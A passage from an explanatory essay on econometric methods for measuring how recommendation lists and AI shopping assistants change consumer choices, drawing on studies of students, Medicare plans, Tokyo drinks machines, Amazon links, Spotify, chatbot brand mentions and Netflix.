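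The researchers treated the goods on the screen as the consideration set, and required students to look at the screen for at least ten seconds to make this assumption more plausible. Most selections contained two to seven goods. Five of the ten goods appeared much less often than the others, and every good was more likely to appear when its price was high. Some shops similarly put their most profitable products where customers will notice them.

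The experiment produced 7,450 choices. For each one, the researchers gave their model the prices of all ten goods and the student's choice, but not which goods had been on the screen. The table compares its results with those of an ordinary choice model, which assumes that students considered all ten goods every time.

| | Effect of price on choosing a good | Effect of price on a good's being shown |
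|---|---|---|
| Menus known | −0.173 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary model, menus hidden | −0.054 | assumed to be zero |
| Consideration model, indirect inference | −0.157 | 0.133 |
| Consideration model, maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.137 |

In the analysis that used the known menus, a one-dollar price increase reduced the odds that a student would choose a good over another one on the screen by about 16%. The ordinary model estimated a reduction of about 5%. Expensive goods had appeared more often, so students had bought them more often, which led the model to underestimate how much higher prices deterred them. The consideration model's two estimates correspond to reductions of about 15% and 18%.

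Both estimates use the same data. Maximum likelihood finds the parameter values that make the students' actual choices most probable. Indirect inference first describes the choices with a flexible formula that allows asymmetric price responses, then adjusts the consideration model until its simulated choices produce the same description. Indirect inference is the more direct test of the method because it shows that the asymmetries themselves contain the information about attention.

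The ordinary model also underestimated how much students liked the goods they were rarely shown. Estimates that used the known menus showed that students liked four of the five rarely shown goods at least as much as the comparison good, but the ordinary model placed all five far below it. Anyone who fits such a model to purchases from an AI's lists could wrongly conclude that customers dislike a product that the AI seldom shows them. The consideration model mostly avoided this error, although its estimates for the rarely shown goods were imprecise. For one of them, its maximum likelihood estimate was much higher than the estimate from the known menus, at 1.47 against 0.37.

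A further test compared explanations for the asymmetries. The data were consistent with the consideration model and clearly ruled out one alternative, in which students considered all ten goods but price mattered more for some goods than for others.

These are good results for a method that used no data on the menus. But the computer drew the menus by exactly the process that the model assumes, with each good appearing independently of the others. The test shows that the method can handle the students' real preferences, but not that it can recover consideration sets that people form in some other way, or that a recommender forms for them.

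### Insurance customers who rarely look

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied a combined version of the model to Medicare Part D, the American programme of prescription drug insurance for older people. This version allows for customers who don't consider alternatives to their current plan, and for others who look at only some of the plans. The data covered 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, who had an average of about 12 plans to choose from. Almost 94% kept the plan they had the year before.

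This may be because people compare the plans and decide that changing is too much trouble, or because they never look. Their response to prices suggests inattention, since decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a person's current plan as to the premiums of the alternatives.

The model estimated that only about 15% of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year, and that those who did considered about seven plans. The estimated cost of getting used to a new plan was $287. In a model that assumed full attention, that cost had to be $1,224 to explain why so few people switched plans. Because $1,224 is nearly as much as the average person spent in a year on premiums and drugs together, the full-attention explanation is hard to believe.

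The researchers used these estimates to simulate a "smart default", which would automatically move people to the cheapest available plan and let them opt out. This is an option set with one marked option, and its estimated influence depends heavily on which model is used. In the full-attention model, everyone who was moved would go straight back to their old plan, so the policy would change no choices. In the limited-attention model, the policy moves 89% of people, and 96% of those stay in the new plan. About 85% of all customers would then have a plan that the policy had picked, and few of them would have switched to it on their own.

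In the simulation, the general policy gained customers an average of $46 each, after subtracting the cost of getting used to a new plan. Moving only people whose savings exceeded that cost affected 24% of customers and gained them an average of $479 each. But if being moved prompted everyone to choose actively, the general policy would leave customers an average of $25 worse off, even if comparing plans took no effort, because people who chose actively tended to pick worse plans.

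No government has tried the policy, so the reliability of these figures depends on how accurately the model divides inertia between inattention and the difficulty of changing.

### When the asymmetry misleads

In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (November 2026), Bhattacharya and Martin challenged the link between asymmetry and attention by showing that price responses can be asymmetric when people consider every option and symmetric when they consider very few.

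The symmetry argument assumes that a dollar counts equally whichever option a person buys. Bhattacharya and Martin give an example with three options in which leftover money is worth more to people who buy the first one. If it is worth 1 + λ times as much, raising the first option's price moves 1 + λ times as many people to the second as the same increase on the second would move to the first. With λ = 0.5, the two responses have the same ratio as the 0.006 and 0.004 in the insurance example. An analyst who put those numbers into the formula would conclude that each dollar made 1% more people attentive, even though everyone was already attentive.

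Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that their assumption about money is substantive. Their student data provide some support for it, because they ruled out an explanation with a separate price effect for each good, which is close to the one in this example. A few dollars' difference on a bookstore purchase is also unlikely to change what a dollar is worth to a student. The objection is stronger for cars, housing or insurance, where the choice can affect how much money a person has left for everything else.

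The opposite case, in which each person considers only a few options but price has no effect on which ones, matters more for AI lists. As long as a dollar counts equally for every option, each person responds symmetrically to the prices of the options they consider, and so does the market as a whole. The method therefore detects inattention only when prices change it. If an AI left a brand out of every list at any price, the purchases of the AI's users could still respond symmetrically to prices, and a test for asymmetry would not detect the omission.

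Bhattacharya and Martin prove that, without stronger assumptions about preferences, purchase data cannot be used to tell whether people overlook an option or dislike it when consideration sets are stable. For example, a customer who has never heard of a drill looks the same in the sales data as one who would never buy it. For any population that overlooks some options, they construct another that considers every option, ranks the overlooked ones last and makes the same choices at every price.

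One extra assumption can separate customers who never noticed a product from those who noticed it and rejected it. If everyone who noticed the product would take it at a low enough price, anyone who still doesn't take it at that price must not have noticed it. For example, if demand for a heavily subsidized product levels off at 70% of customers, the other 30% never considered it. Few sellers are likely to offer discounts large enough to measure this.

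### What the welfare result rescues

Bhattacharya and Martin's main theorem addresses a different question, which is how much money people would need to make up for a price change. They prove that researchers can answer it without knowing what the consideration sets contain, as long as the sets are stable.

Their example is the end of American tax credits for clean vehicles. Suppose this raises the price of one car by $3,750 and another by $7,500, and we want to know what fraction of buyers $5,000 would fully compensate. Imagine giving every buyer an extra $5,000, charging the new price for the first car, and adding only $5,000 to the old price of the second. A buyer who picks the second car has as much money left as before the credits ended, and prefers this to anything available at the new prices with $5,000 in compensation, so that buyer would need more than $5,000. Anyone who picks something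 else would need $5,000 or less. Each buyer chooses from the same private shortlist throughout, so the researcher only needs to know what fraction would pick each option at these prices and incomes.

Much economic analysis is therefore still possible. For example, a government can estimate how much a tax would cost an online shop's customers without first working out which products they looked at. The result holds even if attention and taste are closely related, a case that the method of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl does not allow.

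The theorem doesn't solve the problem of estimating the list's influence, because it keeps each person's consideration set fixed and changes the prices, whereas measuring the changed-choice share requires changing the set. Two populations can need the same compensation for every price change and still respond differently to a new list. Adding the drill to the list could change many purchases if customers had never heard of it, but would change none if they had already rejected it.

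The theorem extends to platforms that add or withdraw listings. Researchers can calculate what customers lose from a withdrawal using only demand before the change, but for an addition they need demand after the new listings appear, because earlier purchases contain no information about options that nobody could consider. In both cases, people must keep paying the same attention to the listings that remain. A platform that removes a few hotels might meet this condition, but one that replaces its ranking system probably wouldn't, because the new order would also change which of the remaining hotels people notice.

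If a shopper hides everything above $100, a price increase can remove an option from view even when the platform leaves its listings alone. Bhattacharya and Martin show that demand data then give only a range for the compensation shoppers would need. If at most 10% of people lose an option this way, at least 90% need no more than the largest price increase. The remaining losses could be any size, because the data do not show how much those people valued the option that disappeared.

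### Lists that follow taste

An AI's operator often has a log of what each person saw, which Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had to do without. In the student experiment, knowing the menus made the estimated effect of price about seven times as precise. If a chatbot composes a new set of options for every request, the operator has to save each answer to have such a log.

A log still records only what was on the screen. The students had at least ten seconds to look at a handful of goods, but a person scrolling through 50 hotels may ignore most of them, so the log would not fully identify that person's consideration set.

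The bigger difficulty is that recommenders choose what to show by predicting what people will like. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's model assumes that the unobserved reasons for noticing an option are unrelated to the unobserved reasons for liking it, and a personalized list breaks this assumption by design. Netflix faces this problem in every row of its home page, and its researchers have built a choice model to separate noticing a title from liking it.

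The earlier drill example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 40% of customers see the drill and half of those buy it, giving it a 20% share. Suppose also that the recommender picked those customers because they seemed likely to want a drill of this kind, and that only 5% of the others would buy it if they saw it. Showing it to everyone would then raise its share to 23%. A model that assumes independence would treat the 40% as chosen at random and predict a share of 50%. It would therefore predict that 30% of choices would change, when only 3% would.

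The chance of seeing one product also depends on which others are on the list. In a top-three list, for example, one product can enter only if another leaves. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl mention that their model does not cover cases where people consider a fixed number of the highest-ranked goods. Many AI lists work this way.

### Recommendations on a Tokyo platform

Randomizing the recommendations removes the link between what people see and what they like. In *Designing Context-Based Marketing*, Kawaguchi, Uetake and Watanabe (2018) combined a randomized experiment with a consideration-set model, using about 460 drinks machines on railway platforms in Tokyo. A camera on each machine estimated the customer's age and sex, and flashing signs then marked certain drinks as recommended. Every drink stayed on display and available, so the signs changed only which ones stood out.

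For two weeks in July 2013, the company randomly assigned certain mornings, afternoons and evenings to show either a chosen set of recommendations or none. The researchers discarded the data from the remaining periods, when the machines made their usual recommendations. In those periods the company probably recommended drinks that were already popular, which would have made the signs look more effective than they were.

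The machines also stocked different drinks, and this helped the researchers to estimate attention. If adding a second drink to a machine reduces sales of the first, some customers must have noticed the newcomer. In the simplest case,

fall in the first drink's share = (fraction who notice the second drink) × (fall in the first drink's share among those who notice it),

with both falls measured as proportions. If the first drink loses 10% of its share overall and 40% among customers who notice the second, a quarter of customers noticed it. Sales data show only the 10%, so splitting it requires something that affects attention but not preference, or the reverse. Kawaguchi and colleagues assumed that price affects which drink people prefer but not which ones they notice. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method avoids that assumption.

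In the 2018 draft, recommending a drink increased its sales by an average of 45%, sales of the other drinks by 6.7%, and the machine's total sales by 8%. These figures compare one recommendation with none, and further recommendations would add less. *Effectiveness of Product Recommendations Under Time and Crowd Pressures*, a companion paper by the same researchers, reports directly from the experiment that sales of both recommended and other drinks rose.

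The other drinks account for most of the extra sales. The average machine stocked about 30 drinks, so a typical drink made up about 33 of every 1,000 sales. Recommending it would add about 15 sales of that drink and 65 of the others. Someone who counted only purchases of the recommended drink would find 48 and credit the sign with too many of them, since about 33 would have happened anyway. They would also miss the extra sales of other drinks, about four-fifths of the total increase.

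Kawaguchi and colleagues also estimated why the signs worked. When they let recommendations affect only attention, a recommended drink's sales rose by 18%. When they let recommendations affect only how much people wanted the drink, its sales rose by 22.5%. A recommendation can therefore make people want an option more as well as notice it, and a model that includes only attention would leave out part of its influence. Attention seemed to account for nearly all of the increase in sales for the machine as a whole, but this result is largely built into the model, which lets a sign on one drink draw attention to the others but not make people want them more.

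The experiment compared the company's recommendations only with no recommendations. But once researchers have estimated attention and preference, they can use the model to predict what people would choose from sets they have never been shown. In the version published in 2021, Kawaguchi and colleagues used it to choose recommendations according to how soon the next train was due, since passengers in a hurry paid less attention to the drinks. They predicted 3.7% more sales than under the company's actual policy. This prediction depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experiment, and checking it would require making recommendations this way on the machines.

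## Amazon's product links: how many clicks would have happened anyway

Some people who bought the recommended drinks in Tokyo would have bought them without the flashing sign. Similarly, some shoppers who click a recommended link in an online shop would have reached the product anyway. Suppose a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a hat recommended beside them. If we count clicks, we attribute that visit to the recommendation, but someone buying winter gloves may also want a hat, and might have found the same page by searching.

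The example comes from *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015). Earlier estimates based on click counts put recommenders' share of a site's activity and revenue at roughly 10% to 30%. Such estimates can be far too high. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list, for example, pairs products that the same people tend to want, so many of its links lead to products the shopper was likely to look for anyway.

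Amazon could measure this by switching the links off for randomly chosen customers, but outsiders can't. Sharma and colleagues instead looked for natural experiments, which are events that change one thing without changing anything else, much as random assignment would.

### A surge of visitors to one product

A sudden surge in visitors to one product's page exposes many extra people to the links there, but it is useful for measuring the links' effect only if interest in the recommended product stays the same. When the writer George Saunders appeared on the television programme *The Colbert Report* in January 2013, many people visited the Amazon page for his new book, and some clicked through to his older ones. But the appearance probably also made people curious about the older books, so some of those who clicked would have searched for them anyway.

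Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in the browsing records of people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records covered 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million users to 1.38 million Amazon products from September 2013 to May 2014. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the type of link a visitor had followed, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from a search.

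Let v be the number of visits to the gloves' page on a given day, and r the number of clicks from there to the hat. Some of the visits, v′, come from people who might have gone to the hat's page without the link, and a fraction σ of these people click. Among the remaining visitors, a fraction ρ click, and these are the clicks that the link caused:

r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′.

Nobody can observe v′. But if interest in the hat is constant, v′ is too, and it drops out when we compare the day of the surge with an ordinary day:

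ρ = Δr / Δv,

where Δ means the change between the two days. Suppose the gloves normally get 100 visits and 12 clicks through to the hat, and on the day of the surge they get 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The extra 1,000 visits brought 30 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. At that rate, the link causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and the other 9 would have happened anyway.

These invented numbers give results close to the study's. The researchers counted a day as a surge if a product had at least ten different visitors and at least five times as many visits as on its median day, on the day before, and on an average day in the previous week. They found 4,774 surges, affecting 4,126 products. They dropped any surge in which direct visits to a recommended product varied by more than 30% of the jump in visits to the surging product, which left 4,314 surges. The estimated ρ was about 3%.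 The recommendations could account for only about a quarter of the clicks before the surges, so at least 75% would probably have happened without them.

The 75% is a minimum for two reasons. The calculation applies ρ to every visitor on an ordinary day, including those who would have found the hat by themselves. It also estimates the effect of removing the links from one page while the rest of Amazon stays the same. If the whole site had no recommendations, shoppers would expect none and would search more.

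About 30% of product visits in the records came through recommendations of some kind. If the links caused a quarter of those, recommendations produced about 8% of all visits. That is close to the result of a 2012 randomized experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite, in which recommendations raised page views on a Latin American shopping site by 5% to 9%.

### Who arrives in a surge

The method measures how often people in a surge click the links and then applies that rate to ordinary visitors. If the surge consisted of people who came for one advertised product and had no interest in browsing, their click rate would be low and wouldn't reflect how ordinary visitors behave. In the glove example, if the link actually caused 6% of ordinary visitors to click, it would account for 6 of the 12 clicks, and the share that would have happened anyway would fall from 75% to 50%.

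Sharma and colleagues checked several versions of this worry. A sale could make the recommended products look expensive by comparison, so they looked up the price histories of 30 products by hand and noticed no price changes on the days of the surges. Leaving out the Christmas season made no significant difference. They did find that surges brought in more people with a strong interest in the product's category than ordinary traffic did. These people might click more because the recommendations suit them, or less because they already know what they want, so this could bias the estimate in either direction.

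The rule that interest in the recommended product must be steady is also fairly loose. With 1,000 extra visits to the gloves, direct visits to the hat could vary by 300 and still pass, although the estimate is based on only 30 extra clicks. If interest in the hat rose a little with the surge, some of those 30 clicks would have happened anyway. The true ρ would then be lower, so the 75% minimum would still hold. A stricter rule would favour recommended products that hardly anyone visits. The links to those products may be unusually dull, which would make recommendations in general look less effective than they are.

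### The split-door method

Surges are rare, and the products that have them are more popular than average. In *Split-Door Criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) used the same browsing records but replaced surges with a more general test. They split visits to a recommended product into those that came through the link and those that came directly. If direct visits to the hat vary independently of visits to the gloves, they conclude that no shared demand is driving both, and treat the clicks from the gloves to the hat as caused by the link.

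The study looked at pairs of products over 15-day periods. It repeatedly replaced the first product's daily visits with numbers drawn at random from the whole data set, and measured how strongly each random version was related to the second product's direct visits. A pair passed only if the real relationship was weaker than in at least 95% of the random versions. More than 7,000 of the 114,000 cases passed, covering over 5,000 products. Lowering the threshold to 80% gave more than 20,000 cases, but about one in five of them might have been wrongly accepted.

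In the cases that passed the stricter test, 2.6% of visits to the first product led to a click on the recommendation, compared with 9.6% across all pairs. This again suggests that nearly 75% of clicks would have happened anyway. The share varied by type of product, from about 50% to 80%.

The method assumes that any demand that brings people through the link also brings at least some people to the product directly. A shopper who would have searched for the hat, but takes the link because it is there, isn't counted as a direct visit. If nearly everyone who wanted both products did this, direct visits would stay flat and the pair would pass the test when it should fail. Sharma and colleagues think at least some of these shoppers would probably go to the hat directly. If some pairs wrongly passed, the links caused even fewer clicks than estimated.

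A bigger concern is that the result may not extend to product pairs that fail the test. The products that passed resemble Amazon's full range in their mix of categories more closely than the products with surges did. But the test selects pairs with unrelated demand, while a recommender is designed to find related ones. A phone and its case, for example, would probably fail. People may click less on loosely related products, whatever their reason for clicking, so part of the gap between 2.6% and 9.6% may come from comparing different kinds of pairs.

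Both studies describe one list on Amazon in 2013 and 2014, which depended on the product and was the same for every visitor. They don't justify applying the 75% to a personalized feed or a chatbot, but they still show that counting clicks can overstate a recommender's effect several times over.

### From clicks to purchases

The toolbar could not identify the encrypted pages on which people paid, so neither study shows what anyone bought. The links could have changed a smaller share of purchases than of clicks, because someone who already wanted a hat is probably more likely to buy one than someone who clicked out of curiosity. The share could also be larger, because a shopper who follows the link sees the hat alone. If the same shopper had searched for it, they would have reached the same page but also seen rival hats, and might have bought one of those. A click that would have happened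 anyway therefore shows that the product would have been in the shopper's consideration set without the link, but not what else would have been in it.

Smith (2025), in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*, reported that Amazon expected Rufus to bring in over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that would not otherwise have happened. Customers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Amazon later raised the sales figure to nearly $12 billion, according to Modern Retail (2026). In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive said that American customers who use its assistant Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

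The glove problem applies to all of these figures. People who ask a chatbot to compare running shoes are often about to buy running shoes, so they would buy more than other visitors even if the chatbot had no effect. Amazon's sales estimate counts purchases made in the seven days after a conversation. A longer window includes more of the chatbot's delayed effects but also more purchases customers had already planned.

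### Withholding recommendations at random

A company that runs its own recommender can run an experiment instead of waiting for a surge. Spotify randomly withholds a small fraction of the recommendations it would normally show and records whether people play the music or podcast anyway. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used these records to look for recommendations that Spotify could drop without losing listeners.

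Spotify counts plays over different periods depending on whether it shows a recommendation, so subtracting the share of people who play something without a recommendation from the share who play it with one doesn't measure the recommendation's effect. The company counts only plays within the next minutes or hours when it shows a recommendation, but counts plays over two days when it withholds one, since people take longer to find things by themselves. If 12% of the first group and 9% of the second played an album, the 3-point difference would not be the recommendation's effect, because the 12% leaves out people in the first group who didn't play it until the next day. Counting both groups over the same two days would fix this.

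Vlontzos and colleagues instead trained a model to predict, for each person and item, the chance of a play with the recommendation and the chance without it. Spotify would then show a recommendation only if the first chance was high and the second was low. A fan who checks an artist's page every week would no longer get a recommendation for that artist's new album.

They tested this rule on millions of users for two weeks, comparing it with a version of the same model that used only the first prediction. The rule cut recommendations shown by 7.1%. Time spent on recommended content fell by 0.37%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.86%. This is good evidence that the dropped recommendations had little effect.

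The researchers also infer that about 93% of the original recommendations were "already incremental", reaching people who would not have found the content otherwise. That doesn't follow, because they had set the model's cutoffs in advance to meet targets for how many recommendations to remove. The 7% removed partly reflects those targets, and a stricter cutoff might have removed 15% with little loss. Many of the remaining recommendations also presumably led to no play, and so changed nothing. The 93% therefore doesn't conflict with the 25% for Amazon, which is a share of clicks.

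### After a chatbot recommends a brand

A chatbot's influence is harder to trace, because people who read a brand's name in an answer rarely click a link there. They search for the brand later, and the website records the visit as coming from the search engine. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, traced this path using a panel of people who agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

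Iannelli and Ai first had to account for visits that would have happened anyway. Chatbots often mention brands that a person already uses, as in "your Netflix download", and visits to the brand's site were already above normal in the three days before such mentions. They therefore focused on recommendations to people who had not searched for the brand, visited its site or looked at its products at a retailer in the previous week. They compared the seven days after the recommendation with matching periods two, three and four weeks earlier for the same person.

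| Within seven days | Earlier weeks | After the recommendation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand by name | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points |
| Visited the brand's site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points |
| Visited its products at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 points |

If the earlier weeks are a fair baseline, about 40% of the searches and 56% of the site visits would have happened anyway. The recommendation would still have roughly doubled both. But fewer than one person in ten searched for the brand, and fewer than one in ten visited its site.

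A person who talks to a chatbot about watches may already be shopping for one, which would raise searches for every watch brand. To check this, the researchers looked at brands of the same kind that the answers had left out. Searches for those brands rose by 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for the recommended brands in the same answers. Passing mentions raised searches by 1.8 points. Across all mentions, a brand's position in the answer made little difference, so being on the list may matter more here than being at the top. The position result is less secure because it includes people who were already customers.

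These comparisons rule out a general interest in watches, but not an existing interest in one brand. If a friend praises a Garmin watch over lunch, someone might ask a chatbot about watches that evening, get Garmin as the answer, and look it up as they would have done anyway. Searches still rose by 3.4 points when the user had not named the brand, so prior interest is less likely to explain the whole effect. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomized design could rule it out.

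The results also call for caution because both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a marketing firm that sells analyses of how AI answers affect consumers. They give margins of error but withhold the number of people in the panel as commercially sensitive, and readers can't check how many recommendations the margins are based on either. They also observed no purchases, and a visit to a retailer's page may not lead to a sale. A company that runs a chatbot could resolve much of this uncertainty by leaving a brand out of randomly chosen answers and comparing what people go on to buy.

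## Netflix's home page: separating taste from recommendation

Netflix decides what appears on its subscribers' home pages, so it can vary those pages and observe what people then watch. But its ordinary viewing records, like those for any personalized list, reflect both the influence of the recommendations and the viewers' own taste. Suppose that on a given day 30 in every 1,000 people who are recommended a sailing documentary watch it, while the average user without the recommendation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching it. Part of that difference comes from Netflix picking people who like sailing. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a model to separate taste from the effect of recommending in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*.

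About 80% of the nearly 97 billion hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026 came through recommendations, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). This much-repeated 80% figure, which had already appeared in a 2015 article, does not separate taste from recommendation. Like the click counts for Amazon's links, it includes choices that people would have made without a recommendation.

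Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method relies on price changes, but Netflix subscribers pay a flat fee for everything, as Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) explains. Zielnicki and colleagues used changes in the home page instead.

### Taste, placement and chance

In the model, each user picks one title a day or watches nothing. If someone watched several titles in a day, the researchers chose one of them at random. In simplified form, the value of title j to user i on day t is

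u_ijt = A_it · B_j + b_ijt + ε_ijt.

The first term is taste. B_j is a list of numbers describing the title, A_it is a matching list describing what the user likes, and their product is large when the two fit. The second term is a bonus the title gets for being recommended. It is zero if the title isn't among the user's recommendations. Otherwise it depends on which of four parts of the page the title occupies, such as the large banner at the top or the first five places in the first five rows. The last term is chance, which covers everything else that might affect the choice that day. The user picks whatever has the highest total.

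Genre and cast predict viewing badly, so the model learns to describe each title from what people watch. For example, it placed *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight* and far from the action film *Faster*. It estimates each user's taste from the titles they have watched and updates the estimate as they watch more. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. They counted viewing that began with either a search or a recommendation.

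To estimate the bonus, the researchers needed people with the same tastes but different pages. Netflix creates such cases by deliberately adding some randomness to its recommendations to help it learn what people like. Two sailing enthusiasts with similar histories might therefore get different pages, and if the one who gets the documentary is more likely to watch it, taste doesn't explain why. The researchers assume that, once they account for the user, the title and the circumstances the recommender uses, whether a title appears is unrelated to how much the person wants to see it.

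This would be wrong if the recommender used information about taste that the model lacked. Someone who just gave a sailing film a thumbs-up may be keener on the documentary than their viewing history suggests. If Netflix then recommends it, the model will attribute some of that enthusiasm to the recommendation, and the estimated bonus will be too large. Zielnicki and colleagues obtained similar estimates from randomized data, so this problem is probably not severe.

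### Checking the model against an experiment

A model that reproduces past viewing can still be wrong about what people would do with a different page. The researchers therefore ran a five-week experiment with a control group and eight treatment groups of about a million users each. Each treatment group saw one category of titles, such as series or unscripted shows, more often in recommendations, and other titles less often because the page has limited space.

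They summarized the results with diversion ratios, which measure where the viewing of a boosted category comes from. Let P_k(g) be the chance that a user picks title k when Netflix boosts category g, and P_k(0) the chance in the control group. The diversion ratio is

D(g→k) = [P_k(g) − P_k(0)] / −Σ_{j in g} [P_j(g) − P_j(0)].

Suppose boosting series adds 10 plays of series per 1,000 users, while plays of one film fall by 3. The film's diversion ratio is 3/10, or 0.3. If the number of people watching nothing falls by 2, the ratio for watching nothing is 0.2, so a fifth of the extra series viewing is new and the rest comes from other titles. We can calculate these ratios from the counts in each arm, without a model of taste.

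The researchers then fitted their model to the control group alone and used it to predict the ratios in the eight arms. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ratios. This is a demanding test because the model had to predict how viewing would move between individual titles in arms whose data were not used to fit it.

However, the experiment changed the page about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so it offers less assurance about replacing the recommender completely. It also boosted whole categories, which tests whether the model correctly identifies which titles people treat as substitutes. It doesn't directly test whether a recommendation has more effect on likely viewers than on unlikely ones, which matters for the model's best-known result.

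### Replacing the recommender

Zielnicki and colleagues used the model to simulate three simpler recommenders. One picked titles at random, and another gave everyone the most popular titles. The third used matrix factorization, which predicts a person's taste from the viewing of people with similar histories. Netflix relied on this method about ten years earlier. Engagement here means how often users watch something on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing, and it rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing.

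| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

All of these baselines still include recommendations. Even the random page has as many recommended titles as the current one, in the same places and with the same bonuses, and users can still search or continue a series they have started. The 16% therefore measures the value of choosing the recommendations well rather than at random. In the model, removing all recommendations would reduce viewing further, because each one adds a bonus. In reality, people might search more, and the model can't predict how much more.

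The 16% implies that on at least 16% of the days when people now watch something, they would watch nothing if the recommendations were random. It is also not the changed-choice share, because it leaves out the days when they would watch a different title. Zielnicki and colleagues don't report how many people would switch, though the figures for concentration suggest that switching matters. Going back to matrix factorization would reduce engagement by only 4% but would concentrate viewing much more on a few titles, and the engagement figure doesn't capture most of that change.

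Netflix has also measured the effect of a much smaller change directly, in an experiment covering nearly 8.6 million people. For 60 days in early 2025, Aridor, Chou and their co-authors kept one group of subscribers on an unchanging version of the recommender, while another group received every update. Those with the updates watched on 0.21% more days and for 0.37% more hours. They also played 1.2% more distinct titles, and their viewing shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

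The researchers point out that 0.21% is about a twentieth of the 4% that the model attributes to replacing matrix factorization. But two months is only a sixtieth of ten years, and a 0.21% gain every two months would have added up to about 13%. Perhaps Netflix has been improving its recommender faster lately, or gains from successive updates overlap or fade. The 4% may also be too low, and Zielnicki and colleagues describe their estimates as likely lower bounds. On the other hand, they used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, and a tuned version might have come closer to the current system.

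*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single Netflix model that replaces the usual sequence of ranking steps and generates the entire home page, much as a chatbot composes an answer. In randomized tests, this model substantially increased the engagement measure that Netflix uses to decide whether to launch a change. Zielnicki and colleagues' model gives a title the same bonus regardless of the titles around it, so it would not capture any benefit from how well the titles on a generated page go together.

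### Dividing up the viewing gap

The model can also explain why people who get a recommendation for a title watch it so much more often than other people. For one title, let a0 be the average user's chance of watching without a recommendation and a1 the chance with one. Let t0 and t1 be the same two chances for targeted users, the users to whom Netflix recommends the title. The figures below are invented for the sailing documentary, but they divide in almost the same proportions as Netflix's averages.

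| Viewers per 1,000 users | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | a0 = 1 | a1 = 3 |
| Targeted user | t0 = 16 | t1 = 30 |

The gap to explain is t1 − a0, or 29 viewers per 1,000. Part of it would exist without any recommendation, because targeted users like sailing more, and the rest is the recommendation's effect on them:

t1 − a0 = (t0 − a0) + (t1 − t0).

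Zielnicki and colleagues then divide the second part by asking how much of this effect an average user would also have experienced:

t1 − a0 = (t0 − a0) + (a1 − a0) + [(t1 − t0) − (a1 − a0)].

They call the three terms selection, exposure and targeting. In the example, selection is 15 viewers. Exposure is 2, because recommending the documentary to average users would raise their viewing from 1 to 3. Targeting is 12, because the recommendation adds 14 viewers among targeted users and 2 of those count as exposure. Across Netflix's titles, with more weight on those it recommends most often, selection accounted for 51.3% of the gap, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%.

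The researchers add selection to targeting and attribute 93% of the gap to the recommender's success in finding the right users. That is a reasonable measure of the recommender's skill but a misleading one of its influence, because the people in the selection term would have watched anyway. Recommending caused the exposure and targeting terms, which together make up 48.7% of the gap. In the example, 16 of the 30 targeted viewers would have watched the documentary without the recommendation, and the other 14 would not.

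The calculation covers one title at a time, and many of the 14 extra viewers would have watched something else, so it doesn't show that recommendations cause 48.7% of viewing on Netflix. A recommendation can strongly affect which title a person picks while having little effect on whether they watch anything.

### How much of the split comes from the model

The model gives every user the same bonus for the same place on the page. Under its standard assumption about chance, the bonus multiplies the odds of watching by a fixed amount, and this alone makes the effect larger for people who were already likely to watch. The large share for targeting therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Netflix finds people who are especially responsive to recommendations.

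If a recommendation triples the odds of watching, a user with a 1% chance rises to 2.9%, a gain of 1.9 percentage points, and a user with a 5% chance rises to 13.6%, a gain of 8.6. If the first is the average user and the second is the targeted one, targeting accounts for the 6.7-point difference between those gains. That is more than half of the 12.6-point gap between the average user without the recommendation and the targeted user with it. Measured by odds, however, neither user was more responsive, because the recommendation tripled the odds for both.

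Targeting will therefore be positive in this model whenever the recommender picks likelier viewers, provided that their chances of watching are still fairly small. The sailing example shows how little the targeting share reveals about responsiveness. There, the recommendation triples the average user's chance but less than doubles the targeted user's, and targeting is still six times as large as exposure. (Netflix's averages combine many titles and places on the page, so they need not follow a single multiplier.)

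The data do affect the result because they determine the size of the bonuses and how accurately the recommender picks likely viewers. In the simulation of matrix factorization, for example, selection, exposure and targeting were roughly equal. But the data can't show that the keenest viewers respond less to recommendations, because the model doesn't allow for it. Some keen viewers surely do respond less. A sailing enthusiast who has waited months for the documentary will search for it the day it comes out. If many targeted users are like this, the model overstates both targeting and the 48.7%.

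Netflix could measure t1 − t0 directly by withholding individual titles at random from likely and unlikely viewers and comparing the effects in the two groups. It would then not have to assume that the bonus is the same for everyone.

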